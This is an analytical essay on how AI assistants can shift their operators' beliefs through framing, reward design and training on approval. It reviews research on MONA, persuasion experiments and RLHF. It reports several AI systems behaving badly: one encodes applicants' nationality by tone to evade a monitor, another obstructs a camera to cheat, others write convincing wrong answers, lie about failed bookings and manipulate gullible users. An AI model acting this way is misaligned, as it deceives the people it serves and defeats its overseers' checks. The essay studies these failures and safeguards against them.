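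In the hospital example, the designer treats the manager's belief as the delicate variable and picks a default action, such as sending the plain briefing. The designer then works out the rating each candidate briefing would earn if the manager's belief were what the default would have produced and the briefing's other effects were unchanged. The assistant maximises that rating. If A(x, b) is the rating that briefing x earns when the manager's belief is b, and B(x) is the belief that x produces, then an ordinary assistant maximises A(x, B(x)), while an assistant with a path-specific objective maximises A(x, B(d)), where d is the default briefing.

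In the earlier table, the manager's rating after reading a briefing equals her score for the writing plus twice her belief that the plan is safe. She gives the writing 8.00 in the plain and confident briefings and 7.90 in the dishonest one, which leaves out the lift. With her belief held at 0.55, the plain and confident briefings each score 9.10 and the dishonest one scores 9.00. The assistant no longer gains by raising her belief that the plan is safe, but the dishonest briefing scores only a tenth of a point lower because this objective removes the reward for misleading her without adding a penalty.

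Causal theorists say an agent has a control incentive over a variable if its action can affect its reward through that variable. The path-specific objective removes this incentive. In a first experiment by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, an agent earns 10 for reaching an ice cream by a short path and 1 for taking a long one, because the ice cream has melted by then. A person blocks the short path, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent does this and earns 10. When the person's position is the delicate variable and is held at "on the path", the short path counts as blocked whatever the agent does, so the agent takes the long one. It never has a reason to remove the person, but if a random move happens to knock the person into the river, it takes the short path.

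A second experiment simulates neural networks that recommend ten types of article to ten types of user. It assumes that users grow fonder of whatever they see. Copies of the best-scoring networks periodically replace the worst, which favours networks whose users have become predictable. Making the users' preferences delicate slowed but didn't stop their drift, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed users' tastes, and accurate ones changed them faster because they kept repeating the same topics.

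The same can happen to the manager. Suppose she finds confident prose slightly clearer and rates its writing 8.05 instead of 8.00. The path-specific assistant then sends her the confident briefing every time because its writing scores higher. Her belief ends up at 0.85 and she moves the patients, although the objective doesn't reward changing her belief.

Holding her belief fixed also removes the assistant's reason to inform her, which is what she wanted it for. *Resist and Update* (2026) describes a similar problem with users' influence on language models. Making a model harder to sway helps it resist pressure but also makes it ignore real evidence, while a model that tracks the user responds to both. The paper's proposed method clamps part of the model's internal state to a counterfactual value to block pressure and let evidence through, and it outperformed the alternatives in the paper's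 tests. A designer can't do this to the manager's brain, so an assistant meant to teach her without swaying her needs an objective that separates evidence from pressure. Beliefs are delicate because such an objective is hard to write.

The designer also faces practical obstacles. They need a causal model of how the assistant affects its operator, a way to observe the operator's beliefs, and an estimate of what those beliefs would have been under the default. Experiments alone can't supply that estimate for effects that unfold over several steps, but a simulation can.

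### Judging one step at a time

An assistant that talks to the same operator for months could make her more trusting in March and collect higher ratings in June. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this, because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. A group at Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cut off that credit with a method they call myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At step i, the objectives are:

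Ordinary: choose the action that maximises rᵢ + E[γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …].

MONA: choose the action that maximises rᵢ + vᵢ.

Here rᵢ is the immediate reward, E is the expected value, and γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. An overseer sets vᵢ by judging how useful the action will be later, without seeing what happens next. A MONA agent can still take actions with long-term benefits, but only if the overseer can see why they would be useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has a control incentive over the current state, reward and approval, but none over later states or rewards. An ordinary agent has a control incentive over all of them.

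One of their experiments is about framing. A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicts the correct decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time, so the agent scores best if its rewrite conveys nationality without the monitor detecting it.

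Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to signal an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, but warned that an English applicant with identical figures had very little disposable income. Neither summary mentioned nationality, but the agent's decisions still depended on it. When the researchers trained the agent with MONA, changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

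They then tried basing approval on outcomes. A frozen model read each summary and decided on the loan, and the result of its decision served as approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to sway the frozen model by tone, even though it was still optimising only one step. This counts against the hindsight ratings that Liang and colleagues recommend. Such ratings stop rewarding overly optimistic predictions, but they reward whatever brings about a good-looking outcome, including unnoticed nudges. They seem safer for a shopper who can check whether the television has 8K resolution than for an operator whose assistant can affect both the decision and how people later measure its success.

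In another experiment, the agent wrote tests for a program and then the program. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests that bad programs could pass, while MONA earned less reward and produced better programs. A third experiment used a small grid world in which an agent should push one block into a hole but can earn more by obstructing a camera and pushing in two blocks. Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using the original data, that the ordinarily trained agent cheated 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did.

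Those MONA agents had a perfect source of approval. Heath replaced it with a judge that had learned from examples, as any practical judge would have to. His best run showed no cheating, but the agent did what it was supposed to only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, while the original work used about a million, so the lack of cheating may only mean that the agent hadn't yet learned to do much.

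MONA doesn't remove the incentive to mislead within a single step, such as the hospital briefing. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can still gain by making a human rater think its action will turn out well, and that MONA can't prevent sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy). They advise designers to make steps small enough for an overseer to judge accurately, but small choices that the manager approves one at a time can still add up to a misleading briefing.

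### Influence without an incentive

If these methods worked perfectly together, the assistant would gain nothing, now or later, by changing what its operator believes. It would still change her beliefs, because every briefing does. She might be better off with an assistant that deliberately steers her towards the truth, or safer with one that doesn't steer her at all.

The best reason to prefer influence that the assistant isn't steering is that nothing is searching for the overseer's weaknesses. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a state "stable" if side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which someone who knows the trick can open in seconds but a child is unlikely to open by banging it on the floor. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and others pull them in many directions. Farquhar and colleagues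 make a related argument about MONA. It doesn't guarantee that an agent will never stumble on a harmful strategy, but they think a strategy that looks good over a long period and is actually bad is hard to find by accident, so an agent that isn't looking for one will probably miss it.

Unsteered influence is also easier to study. The apple-collecting agent learned to evade its detector because doing so increased its reward. An assistant with nothing to gain from the manager's overconfidence has no reason to hide its effect on her. An auditor could measure the bias by giving the assistant's briefings to a few hundred readers and comparing their beliefs with the evidence.

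If nobody steers an influence, nobody corrects it either. In the recommender experiment, tastes drifted even when the recommendations were random. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point to a worse case, in which the articles a user finds most interesting would also radicalise him. A system that tries only to interest him then radicalises him quite reliably. They take this worry from earlier work by Armstrong and Gorman, who showed that a system with no incentive to control a variable may still push it systematically if that variable is correlated with what the system optimises.

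Misleading someone by emphasis is also easier to stumble on than an elaborate fraud, and one of the manager's three truthful briefings did it. Habit can also be surprisingly strong. In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still left nationality out and conveyed it by tone. The researchers think this was because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training began.

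Deliberate steering could correct such habits, but the manager would then depend on the assistant's estimate. If it wrongly put the probability at 0.90, it would order and emphasize the facts to lead her to 0.90, and her own reading would no longer be an independent check. The designer would also have to specify which influences are good. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of doing this for people whose preferences change. Each either permitted influence that seems plainly bad or was so cautious that, in many settings, the best action was to do nothing.

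That result is about preferences, and beliefs about whether a building is safe are easier to target. People eventually find out whether the lifts worked, so a hospital can check whether plans that its assistant rates at 60% turn out safe about 60% of the time. Steering the manager towards an estimate tested in this way seems better than letting the assistant's house style influence the manager by accident. No such test exists for what the hospital ought to value, so the case for giving the assistant no incentive at all is much stronger there. But that case assumes that people's views are stable. The stability that comes from hearing many competing voices may not last when people hear mostly from one assistant with one set of habits. The mildest way to test this assumption is to change only the order or emphasis of true statements and measure how far people's beliefs move.

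## How framing changes beliefs without a false statement

A writer who states only true things still has to choose which facts to include, what to put first, what to stress, what to compare the case with, how sure to sound and how to explain what happened. These choices are all part of framing, and each can change what a reader believes.

### Six choices open to a truthful writer

Suppose the evidence on the hospital's weekend move consists of three facts, and the manager starts at even odds that the plan is safe. The two successful rehearsals should multiply her odds by 3, the moving team's experience should double them, and the lift's two failures should divide them by 4. If she weighs all three correctly, she ends at odds of 1.5 to 1, a warranted belief of 0.60 that the plan is safe.

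If the briefing leaves out the lift, she ends at odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.86. She would object if she knew, so seeking her approval can prevent the omission. But a real move also involves hundreds of smaller facts, none important enough for her to complain if it is missing, and any readable briefing has to drop most of them. Suppose there are twelve such facts, six that should each multiply her odds by 1.2 and six that should each divide them by 1.2, and the briefing has room for six. With three from each side, she stays at 0.60. With four favourable facts and two unfavourable ones she reaches 0.68, and with six favourable ones she reaches 0.82 and moves the patients.

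The order of the facts matters if she reads the beginning more closely than the rest. Suppose each fact after the first multiplies her odds by only the square root of its full factor, so that the lift's failures, when they come second or later, halve her odds instead of quartering them. A briefing that opens with the rehearsals then leaves her with a probability of 0.68, and one that opens with the lift leaves her with 0.38.

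Emphasis can have the same effect, even if the order doesn't change. If the lift's failures appear as one line in a table and she gives them half their proper weight, she ends at 0.75. If they come with a photograph of a trolley stuck between floors and she gives them 1.5 times their proper weight, she ends at 0.43.

The writer also chooses a comparison class, the group of past cases that tells the reader what to expect. Suppose 90% of all ward moves in the region go smoothly, but only 50% of those with more than thirty patients do. The manager's plan belongs to both groups. If she starts from 50%, the three facts raise her estimate to 60%, and if she starts from 90%, they raise it to 93%. The narrower group is often the better guide, but it contains fewer cases, so a writer can defend either choice.

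An assistant can also mislead with vague statements of confidence. "The plan will probably be safe" is true whether the probability is 0.60 or 0.90, so the reader has to guess which the assistant means. Writing "60%" removes most of this ambiguity, so using a number is one of the easiest protections against misleading prose.

Finally, the writer can offer an explanation. If the lift failed in the spring and has worked since, the writer can say that an engineer fixed it or that it has kept working by luck. This choice can change her beliefs a lot, even though she already knows every fact the explanation covers.

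### Lives saved and lives lost

These numbers are invented, and a careful reader might resist much of the effect. The best-known evidence that people respond to wording alone is an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Participants chose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people.

One group read that the first programme would save 200 of 600 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme. If 200 of the 600 live, 400 die, so the two groups faced the same choice.

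The experiment measured choices, not beliefs. People may have expected the same outcomes under both wordings but felt differently about them. An assistant can therefore lead an operator to a bad decision without changing how likely she thinks any outcome is, although the main worry in this case is what she comes to believe.

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie give a good reason not to take such results as proof of irrationality. Two logically equivalent descriptions can give a listener different information, because speakers don't choose their descriptions at random. For example, people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it was full before, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably infer that someone has been drinking from it. A doctor who talks about how many patients a treatment saves may likewise be implicitly recommending it.

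This defends the reader's rationality, but it also explains how an assistant's habit could mislead a rational reader. Suppose the manager's human colleagues often know more than they write down. They open with good news 80% of the time when they privately think a plan is safe, and 40% of the time when they don't. When a colleague's report opens with the rehearsals, she is right to double her odds that the plan is safe, which raises her probability from 0.60 to 0.75. If the assistant opens with good news every time, its opening gives her no information about safety, and she should stay at 0.60. But if she reads the assistant as she reads her colleagues, she will still move to 0.75.

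She could learn to ignore the assistant's openings, but she would need to know its habits, and she can't discover them from one briefing.

### Persuading with an explanation

Economists usually study persuasion as a matter of disclosing information, as in the theory called Bayesian persuasion. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study a persuader who discloses nothing. The listener already has the data, and the persuader only proposes a way to interpret it. They call this interpretation a model, and it specifies how likely the data would be under each possible state of the world. The listener adopts whichever model she has heard that makes the data most likely. In symbols, she prefers model m to model m′ when

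Pr(h | m, μ₀) ≥ Pr(h | m′, μ₀),

where h is the history she has observed and μ₀ is her prior belief about the state of the world.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) gave an example in the working-paper version. An entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor wants to know how likely the sixth is to succeed. Before looking at the record, she considers every success rate θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. In fact, the same rate applies to all the companies, so with three successes in five attempts, her forecast should be (3 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 57%.

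A persuader tells her that things changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. With three successes in three attempts, her forecast becomes (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 80%. She checks each story against the record:

Same rate throughout: ∫(1 − θ)²θ³ dθ = 1/60, or about 1.7%.

A new rate after two failures: ∫(1 − θ)² dθ × ∫θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or about 8.3%.

The record is five times as likely under the false story as under the true one, so she adopts the false story, even though the persuader has told her nothing false about any company.

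The persuader in this example wants her to invest, but her rule for choosing a story doesn't depend on what he wants. Suppose the hospital's lift failed its first two tests and passed the next three, though its reliability never changed. The manager asks an assistant to make sense of the results. The assistant has no view about what she should do. It looks for the explanation that fits best, and considers that the lift's reliability might have changed once. A change after the second test gives these results the highest probability, 8.3%, compared with 1.7% to 2.8% for a change at any other point. So the assistant writes that the lift seems to have been reliable since the second failure, and she puts the chance that it works next time at 80% instead of 57%.

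If the lift had passed three tests and then failed two, the same method would have produced a story about a lift that is wearing out, and a forecast of 25% instead of 57%. The method selects tidy stories, whether the news is good or bad, and in this kind of record a tidy story exaggerates the most recent results.

This is worse for the operator than a near-tie. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people find an explanation more compelling when it fits the data better. If so, the manager may prefer the false explanation to the true one, and more accurate estimates of her approval would make the assistant more likely to give her the false one.

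Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that this kind of persuasion is limited because models that fit the data better move beliefs less. If a model makes the data unsurprising, the listener has little reason to change her mind. Nobody can persuade a basketball fan that a player who made one free throw is the next LeBron James, because ordinary players make free throws all the time. The listener is easiest to mislead when the true explanation fits badly, which happens when the data are very random. A longer record may not help her, since it contains more points at which something might have changed.

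The result also depends on strong assumptions about the listener. She can't think of explanations herself, ignores that the persuader chose his after seeing the data, and has no prior view about which explanations are plausible. The last assumption matters a lot in the lift example. If the manager had thought there was a 10% chance that the lift's reliability would change after exactly the second test, and a 90% chance that it wouldn't change at all, she would have combined the two explanations and forecast 65%, which is closer to 57% than to 80%. However, Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results stay qualitatively the same when listeners average over explanations or are more sceptical of biased persuaders.

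Hearing from several persuaders doesn't reliably protect a listener from being misled. Each persuader has to offer an explanation that fits past events at least as well as the others do, so competition favours explanations that fit too closely, and the listener learns too little from real evidence. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that even a persuader who wants the listener to hold correct beliefs may do better with an untrue model that overfits the past, because a rival could offer one that fits better than the true model.

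An explanation can also help and mislead at once. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's *Online Appendix* divides the effect of persuasion on the listener into what she would gain by replacing her own interpretation with the true one, and what she gains or loses because the persuader's interpretation differs from the true one. The manager might do better with the assistant's explanation than with her own confused first guess, and so have good reason to keep using it, but still do worse than she would with the truth.

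The explanation can come before the data. Aina, building on this work, studies a persuader who supplies ways to interpret a result without controlling or knowing what it will be. An assistant that explains to a new manager how to interpret lift tests is in this position, and it may influence decisions about results it never sees.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

*Artificial Influence* (2023) treats any process by which an AI system changes its users' beliefs as persuasion, even if no one intended the change. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who talked at length with the company's language model LaMDA in 2022 and became convinced that it was sentient, though Google had not meant it to persuade him. The case shows that unintended influence can be strong, but it involves one man and a belief that many philosophers doubt, so it is weak evidence of how a balanced-looking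 answer affects ordinary readers.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others used an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-3. Whenever these writers paused, the assistant suggested how to continue, and they could accept its words one at a time or ignore them. The researchers had secretly set it up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

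Afterwards, participants answered a survey about social media, and 500 other people judged the opinions in the posts. The assistant's slant affected what participants wrote and what they said they believed. Jakesch and colleagues call this latent persuasion. The influence comes from making some opinions easier to express than others, whereas in ordinary persuasion someone crafts a message to convince an audience. They point out that a language model may be slanted by accident, and that its developers may not know.

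According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), later work has also found that opinionated writing assistants change people's minds on a range of social issues, often without users noticing. Other research found that people's writing takes on both the framing and the positive or negative opinions of biased suggestions.

For the hospital manager, the assistant in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment resembles one with a steady tie-breaker. It had no plan for the participant and continued the text with a constant slant. But the researchers chose that slant, deliberately made it strong, and had trouble maintaining it. GPT-3 tended to follow participants who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. The experiment shows what a strong, steady slant does to users, but not whether ordinary assistants have one. It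 also doesn't isolate the effect of order or emphasis, because the suggestions contained one-sided arguments.

### Assistants with instructions to persuade

Language models can be very persuasive when asked to be. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. These results measure how persuasive a system can be when it tries, not how it influences people by accident.

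*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports an experiment that seems at first to address the accidental case. The researchers recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, and rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. A third of them then read cards, and the rest discussed the topic with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The researchers "explicitly steered" the model in half of these conversations and "non-explicitly steered" it in the other half.

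Both models had a covert goal, such as getting the person to oppose a policy, and even the cards favoured one side. The researchers instructed the explicitly steered model to use specific manipulative cues. They told the non-explicitly steered model to advocate one side without inventing misinformation or deceiving the participant, and left out only the instruction to manipulate. Because both models were trying to persuade, neither shows what an assistant does without a persuasive goal.

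The study does help answer the narrower question of how much less effective a persuader is without deliberate manipulation. The table shows the share of participants who moved in the direction of the cards or the model. A view counts as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned that way moved at least half of the remaining distance, and as switched if someone on the other side crossed the midpoint.

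| Topic and outcome | One-sided cards | Model with a goal | Model with a goal and instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy, switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Investment, switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health, switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy, the two versions of the model did about equally well, and any difference could easily be due to chance. On investments, instructions to manipulate helped only with people who already leaned toward the model's position. Most of the effect came from giving the model a side to argue, and little came from telling it to play on fear or guilt.

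On health, a capable model with a persuasive goal but no instructions to manipulate was less effective than the cards, which were six short reviews supposedly from a focus group. Its odds of strengthening a view were 0.73 times those of the cards (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). It also got fewer people to switch views, though that difference could be chance.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest two reasons. The cards on health worked unusually well, perhaps because people trusted reviews by other users more than the analysts' opinions and search summaries on the other cards. Safety training on health topics may also have held the model back. Participants found it more repetitive on health than on other topics, and rated its knowledge of health at 2.78 out of 5, compared with 4.32 for policy. Either way, intent to persuade is a poor predictor of the size of the effect. The format of a message,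 such as a patient's story instead of an expert's summary, can matter more, and an assistant may use a format by default.

An automated judge also searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, false urgency and blaming an out-group. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the model instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% from the other version. Yet the two versions changed beliefs by almost the same amount. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less belief change, and blaming an out-group with more. The exact rates are uncertain because the judge's labels matched those of experts well on clear examples, but matched those of human raters only 57% of the time on difficult ones.

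None of the eight cues concerns which facts a model presents first or which it omits. Yet Akbulut and colleagues note that, in a 2025 study by Hackenburg and others, the factual richness of a model's responses persuaded people more than personalisation or a larger model did. A system can therefore persuade people in ways that look much like informing them, and a search for guilt trips and false urgency would miss this.

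### Tactics and the size of belief change

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested more directly whether signs of manipulation predict changes in belief. They recruited 1,035 people in Britain and the United States to ask OpenAI's GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. Before and after the conversation, each person rated a related statement, such as "AI can provide emotional or mental health support", from 0 to 100.

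In four of the six versions, GPT-4o had a hidden incentive, either harmful, like making the user more dependent on it, or benign, like encouraging healthy ways of coping. At each turn, the researchers offered the model three tactics chosen at random from a list that included flattery, scarcity and framing an outcome as a gain or a loss. It could use one or none. In the other two, GPT-4o was a neutral assistant instructed to give balanced pros and cons.

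People's ratings moved an average of 15.7 points up or down. The researchers then ran several existing manipulation tests on all the conversations and compared the results with the size of each person's change. Three tests that look for manipulative strategies had correlations between −0.02 and 0.04 with belief change, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Only an overall rating of how persuasive the conversation was did better, with a correlation of just 0.14.

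The presence of a recognisable tactic barely predicted how much someone changed their mind, but the odds that a person moved towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the model had a hidden harmful incentive. Shen and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Sabour and others, in which a covert incentive alone was nearly as effective as explicit psychological strategies. Together with the policy results from Akbulut and colleagues, these findings suggest that a model's general direction influences people more than the tactics that current detectors look for.

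The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the detectors may be inaccurate. When two trained people labelled the tactics in a sample of GPT-4o's responses, they chose the same label only 55% of the time. A noisy measure of tactics would correlate poorly with belief change even if the tactics worked well.

Language models given the whole conversation and the person's starting rating predicted the change better, with correlations from 0.38 to 0.46. Some of this accuracy may come from the starting rating alone, since a person who begins at 95 has far more room to fall than to rise. Still, a reader of the full text would probably notice influences that a checklist of tactics misses.

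### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured how an ordinary assistant with no persuasive goal changes beliefs through choices nobody asked it to make, which is the evidence most needed for the argument about near-ties. Shen and colleagues' neutral assistants come closest, but they were instructed to be balanced, which few people add to a question, and the paper doesn't report their effect on beliefs separately. All the participants also talked to GPT-4o between their two ratings. Some of the 15.7-point average change may be ordinary variation in where people place a slider each time, and measuring that variation would require a group that rated the statement twice without a conversation.

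A change in someone's beliefs also would not by itself show that a neutral assistant had misled them. Someone who learns that an investment is risky ought to change their mind about it. To tell learning from manipulation, researchers need to know what the evidence supports, but a statement like "AI tools in education can be beneficial for learning" has no agreed correct rating.

A suitable experiment could use questions whose answers researchers can check later, such as whether a building project will finish on time. An ordinary assistant would write many briefings on each project from the same file of evidence. Some readers would rate the briefings, with as much time and access to the file as they wanted, while others would read one briefing each and estimate the probability that the project will finish on time. The researchers could look for briefings with nearly equal ratings that left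 readers with very different estimates. If they found many, they could check whether the assistant's usual choice of briefing pushed readers away from the truth, and whether it pushed them all in the same direction.

The experiment would also have to run for longer than one sitting. Shen and colleagues recorded beliefs immediately after the conversation and did not check whether the changes lasted. A brief effect might still be enough to influence a manager who decides the same afternoon, but it may wear off if she waits until the next morning.

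## What models trained on human approval do to their judges

Nobody has run that experiment, but several groups have studied language models trained on people's ratings. Their results are relevant to near-ties because anyone who built an approval-directed assistant today would probably start from such a model. The model's habits would then determine which answer the assistant gives when the operator likes several equally well.

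Suppose the hospital's assistant always sounds confident. If confident briefings earned higher ratings during training, the habit is a form of rating-seeking, even if the assistant never thinks about ratings when it writes. If confident and cautious briefings earned the same ratings, the habit came from somewhere else, such as confident reports in the text the model first learned from, and any misleading it does is aimless. The manager can't tell which by reading the briefing. The difference matters to a designer because more careful rating can remove a habit that careless rating rewarded, but not one that had no effect on ratings.

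### Wrong answers that convince

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this teaches a model to be right or only to seem right. They used two models, both small by current standards. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote Python programs.

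For the reading task, they tried two reward models, which predict ratings. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors pick the better of two models' answers. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with two or three simple tests.

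Thirty-five experienced readers judged the reading answers. They had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. All the judges earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
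|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the change in the judges' error rate isn't just due to the model getting different questions wrong. With the task-specific reward, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random. Reduced effort doesn't explain this either, since the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

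Before training, the reading model often revealed its mistake by starting to defend one option and ending up defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and it invented or selected quotations that seemed to support them. The programming model began to write tangled programs that the students couldn't follow, so they relied on their own tests, which the programs passed. One of these programs passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

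Wen and colleagues call this unintended sophistry because the developers never asked for it. The reward still favoured it, since a wrong answer with a persuasive argument scored higher than a wrong answer with a muddled one. The behaviour is therefore rating-seeking, although the model may have had no plan to deceive anyone. Other researchers had built a detector that uses a model's internal activity, and it almost perfectly identified the flawed programs written by a model deliberately trained to plant flaws. A similar detector did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' model. We would expect this if the model had only picked up persuasive habits, but detectors can also fail for more ordinary reasons.

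### What the reward left open

The reading results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model never received the passage, while the model in training received only the passage's opening. When they had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it classified 86% to 88% of them as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could raise its reward mainly by giving answers that sounded correct.

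Chandna and colleagues then re-ran the Chatbot Arena version, but gave both models the full passage, replaced the original model with a newer one and had it reason before answering. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, while accuracy in the original set-up had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

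Wen's team defends the design in a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique. They say that training software often cuts text short, and that people in a hurry can't check a long passage either. The second point is fair, but the judges in the study at least had the passage in front of them. As for the first, a developer who noticed that cut text left a model training on questions it couldn't answer would fix the problem.

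The critique also has gaps, since it re-ran only one of the three settings and used no human judges. A model that is right 72% of the time may still be very convincing when it is wrong. The programming problems were also too long for the model's input in about a third of cases, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect in that setting. The programming result is therefore the better evidence that a reward based on quick checks teaches a model to pass them.

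The re-run also found that, in the original set-up, the trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Even before RLHF, the model that Wen and colleagues had released chose B in 88.5% of cases. In most cases neither the model nor its reward model could tell which option was correct, so the choice of letter was nearly arbitrary, and training made one letter the default tie-breaker. The reward model may have slightly preferred one letter, which would make this an error in the approval estimate rather than just a habit. Either way, a preference for B does no systematic damage, because B is right about as often as A, but a preference for confident prose would do systematic damage.

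Wen and colleagues' control run was more reassuring. They trained the same models on correctness, rewarding the reading model only for choosing the right option and not for its argument. Accuracy rose, while approval rose only slightly or even fell, and judges' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than in the main experiment. The reading model's arguments were weak rather than misleading, and often so unconvincing that judges answered "unsure". This was one small study of 160 questions, but it suggests that most of the extra persuasiveness in the main experiment came from rewarding approval.

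### Users who are easy to please

A model trained on ratings from its users can learn which of them it can fool, because users tell it more about themselves than paid raters usually do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Most of the conversations lasted one or two turns.

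In one setting, the user asks the assistant to book a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users who hear about the error tend to give a thumbs-down. The assistant learned to claim it had made the booking, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of the trip.

Another setting imitates therapy. Some simulated users reward the assistant for encouraging a harmful wish, such as a wish to take drugs, and their background notes suggest that they are gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The rest reward sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to recognise and encourage them while still advising everyone else properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

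This is a very clear case of rating-seeking, but the researchers built the opportunity into the ratings, and no real users took part. Williams and colleagues reply that a developer only has to believe that a few real people rate answers this way, because the model finds those people by itself.

As one attempted remedy, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. That question contains no false statement. With lying no longer rewarded, the pressure for good ratings led the assistant to use emphasis and suggestion, which the filter was worse at catching. Adding ordinary safety training didn't help much either, even when it made up three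 quarters of the data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

Williams and colleagues also gave a trained model a hidden scratchpad where it could write out its reasoning before answering. The model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and quite often it planned to manipulate the user for the user's own good. The scratchpad had never been scored in training. An operator whose approval depended on the reasoning would object to an open plan to manipulate someone, but would find it harder to object to a kind-sounding reason for bad advice, particularly as the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer.

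### The GPT-4o update

Users' ratings visibly affected ChatGPT's behaviour in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI explains that the update's changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

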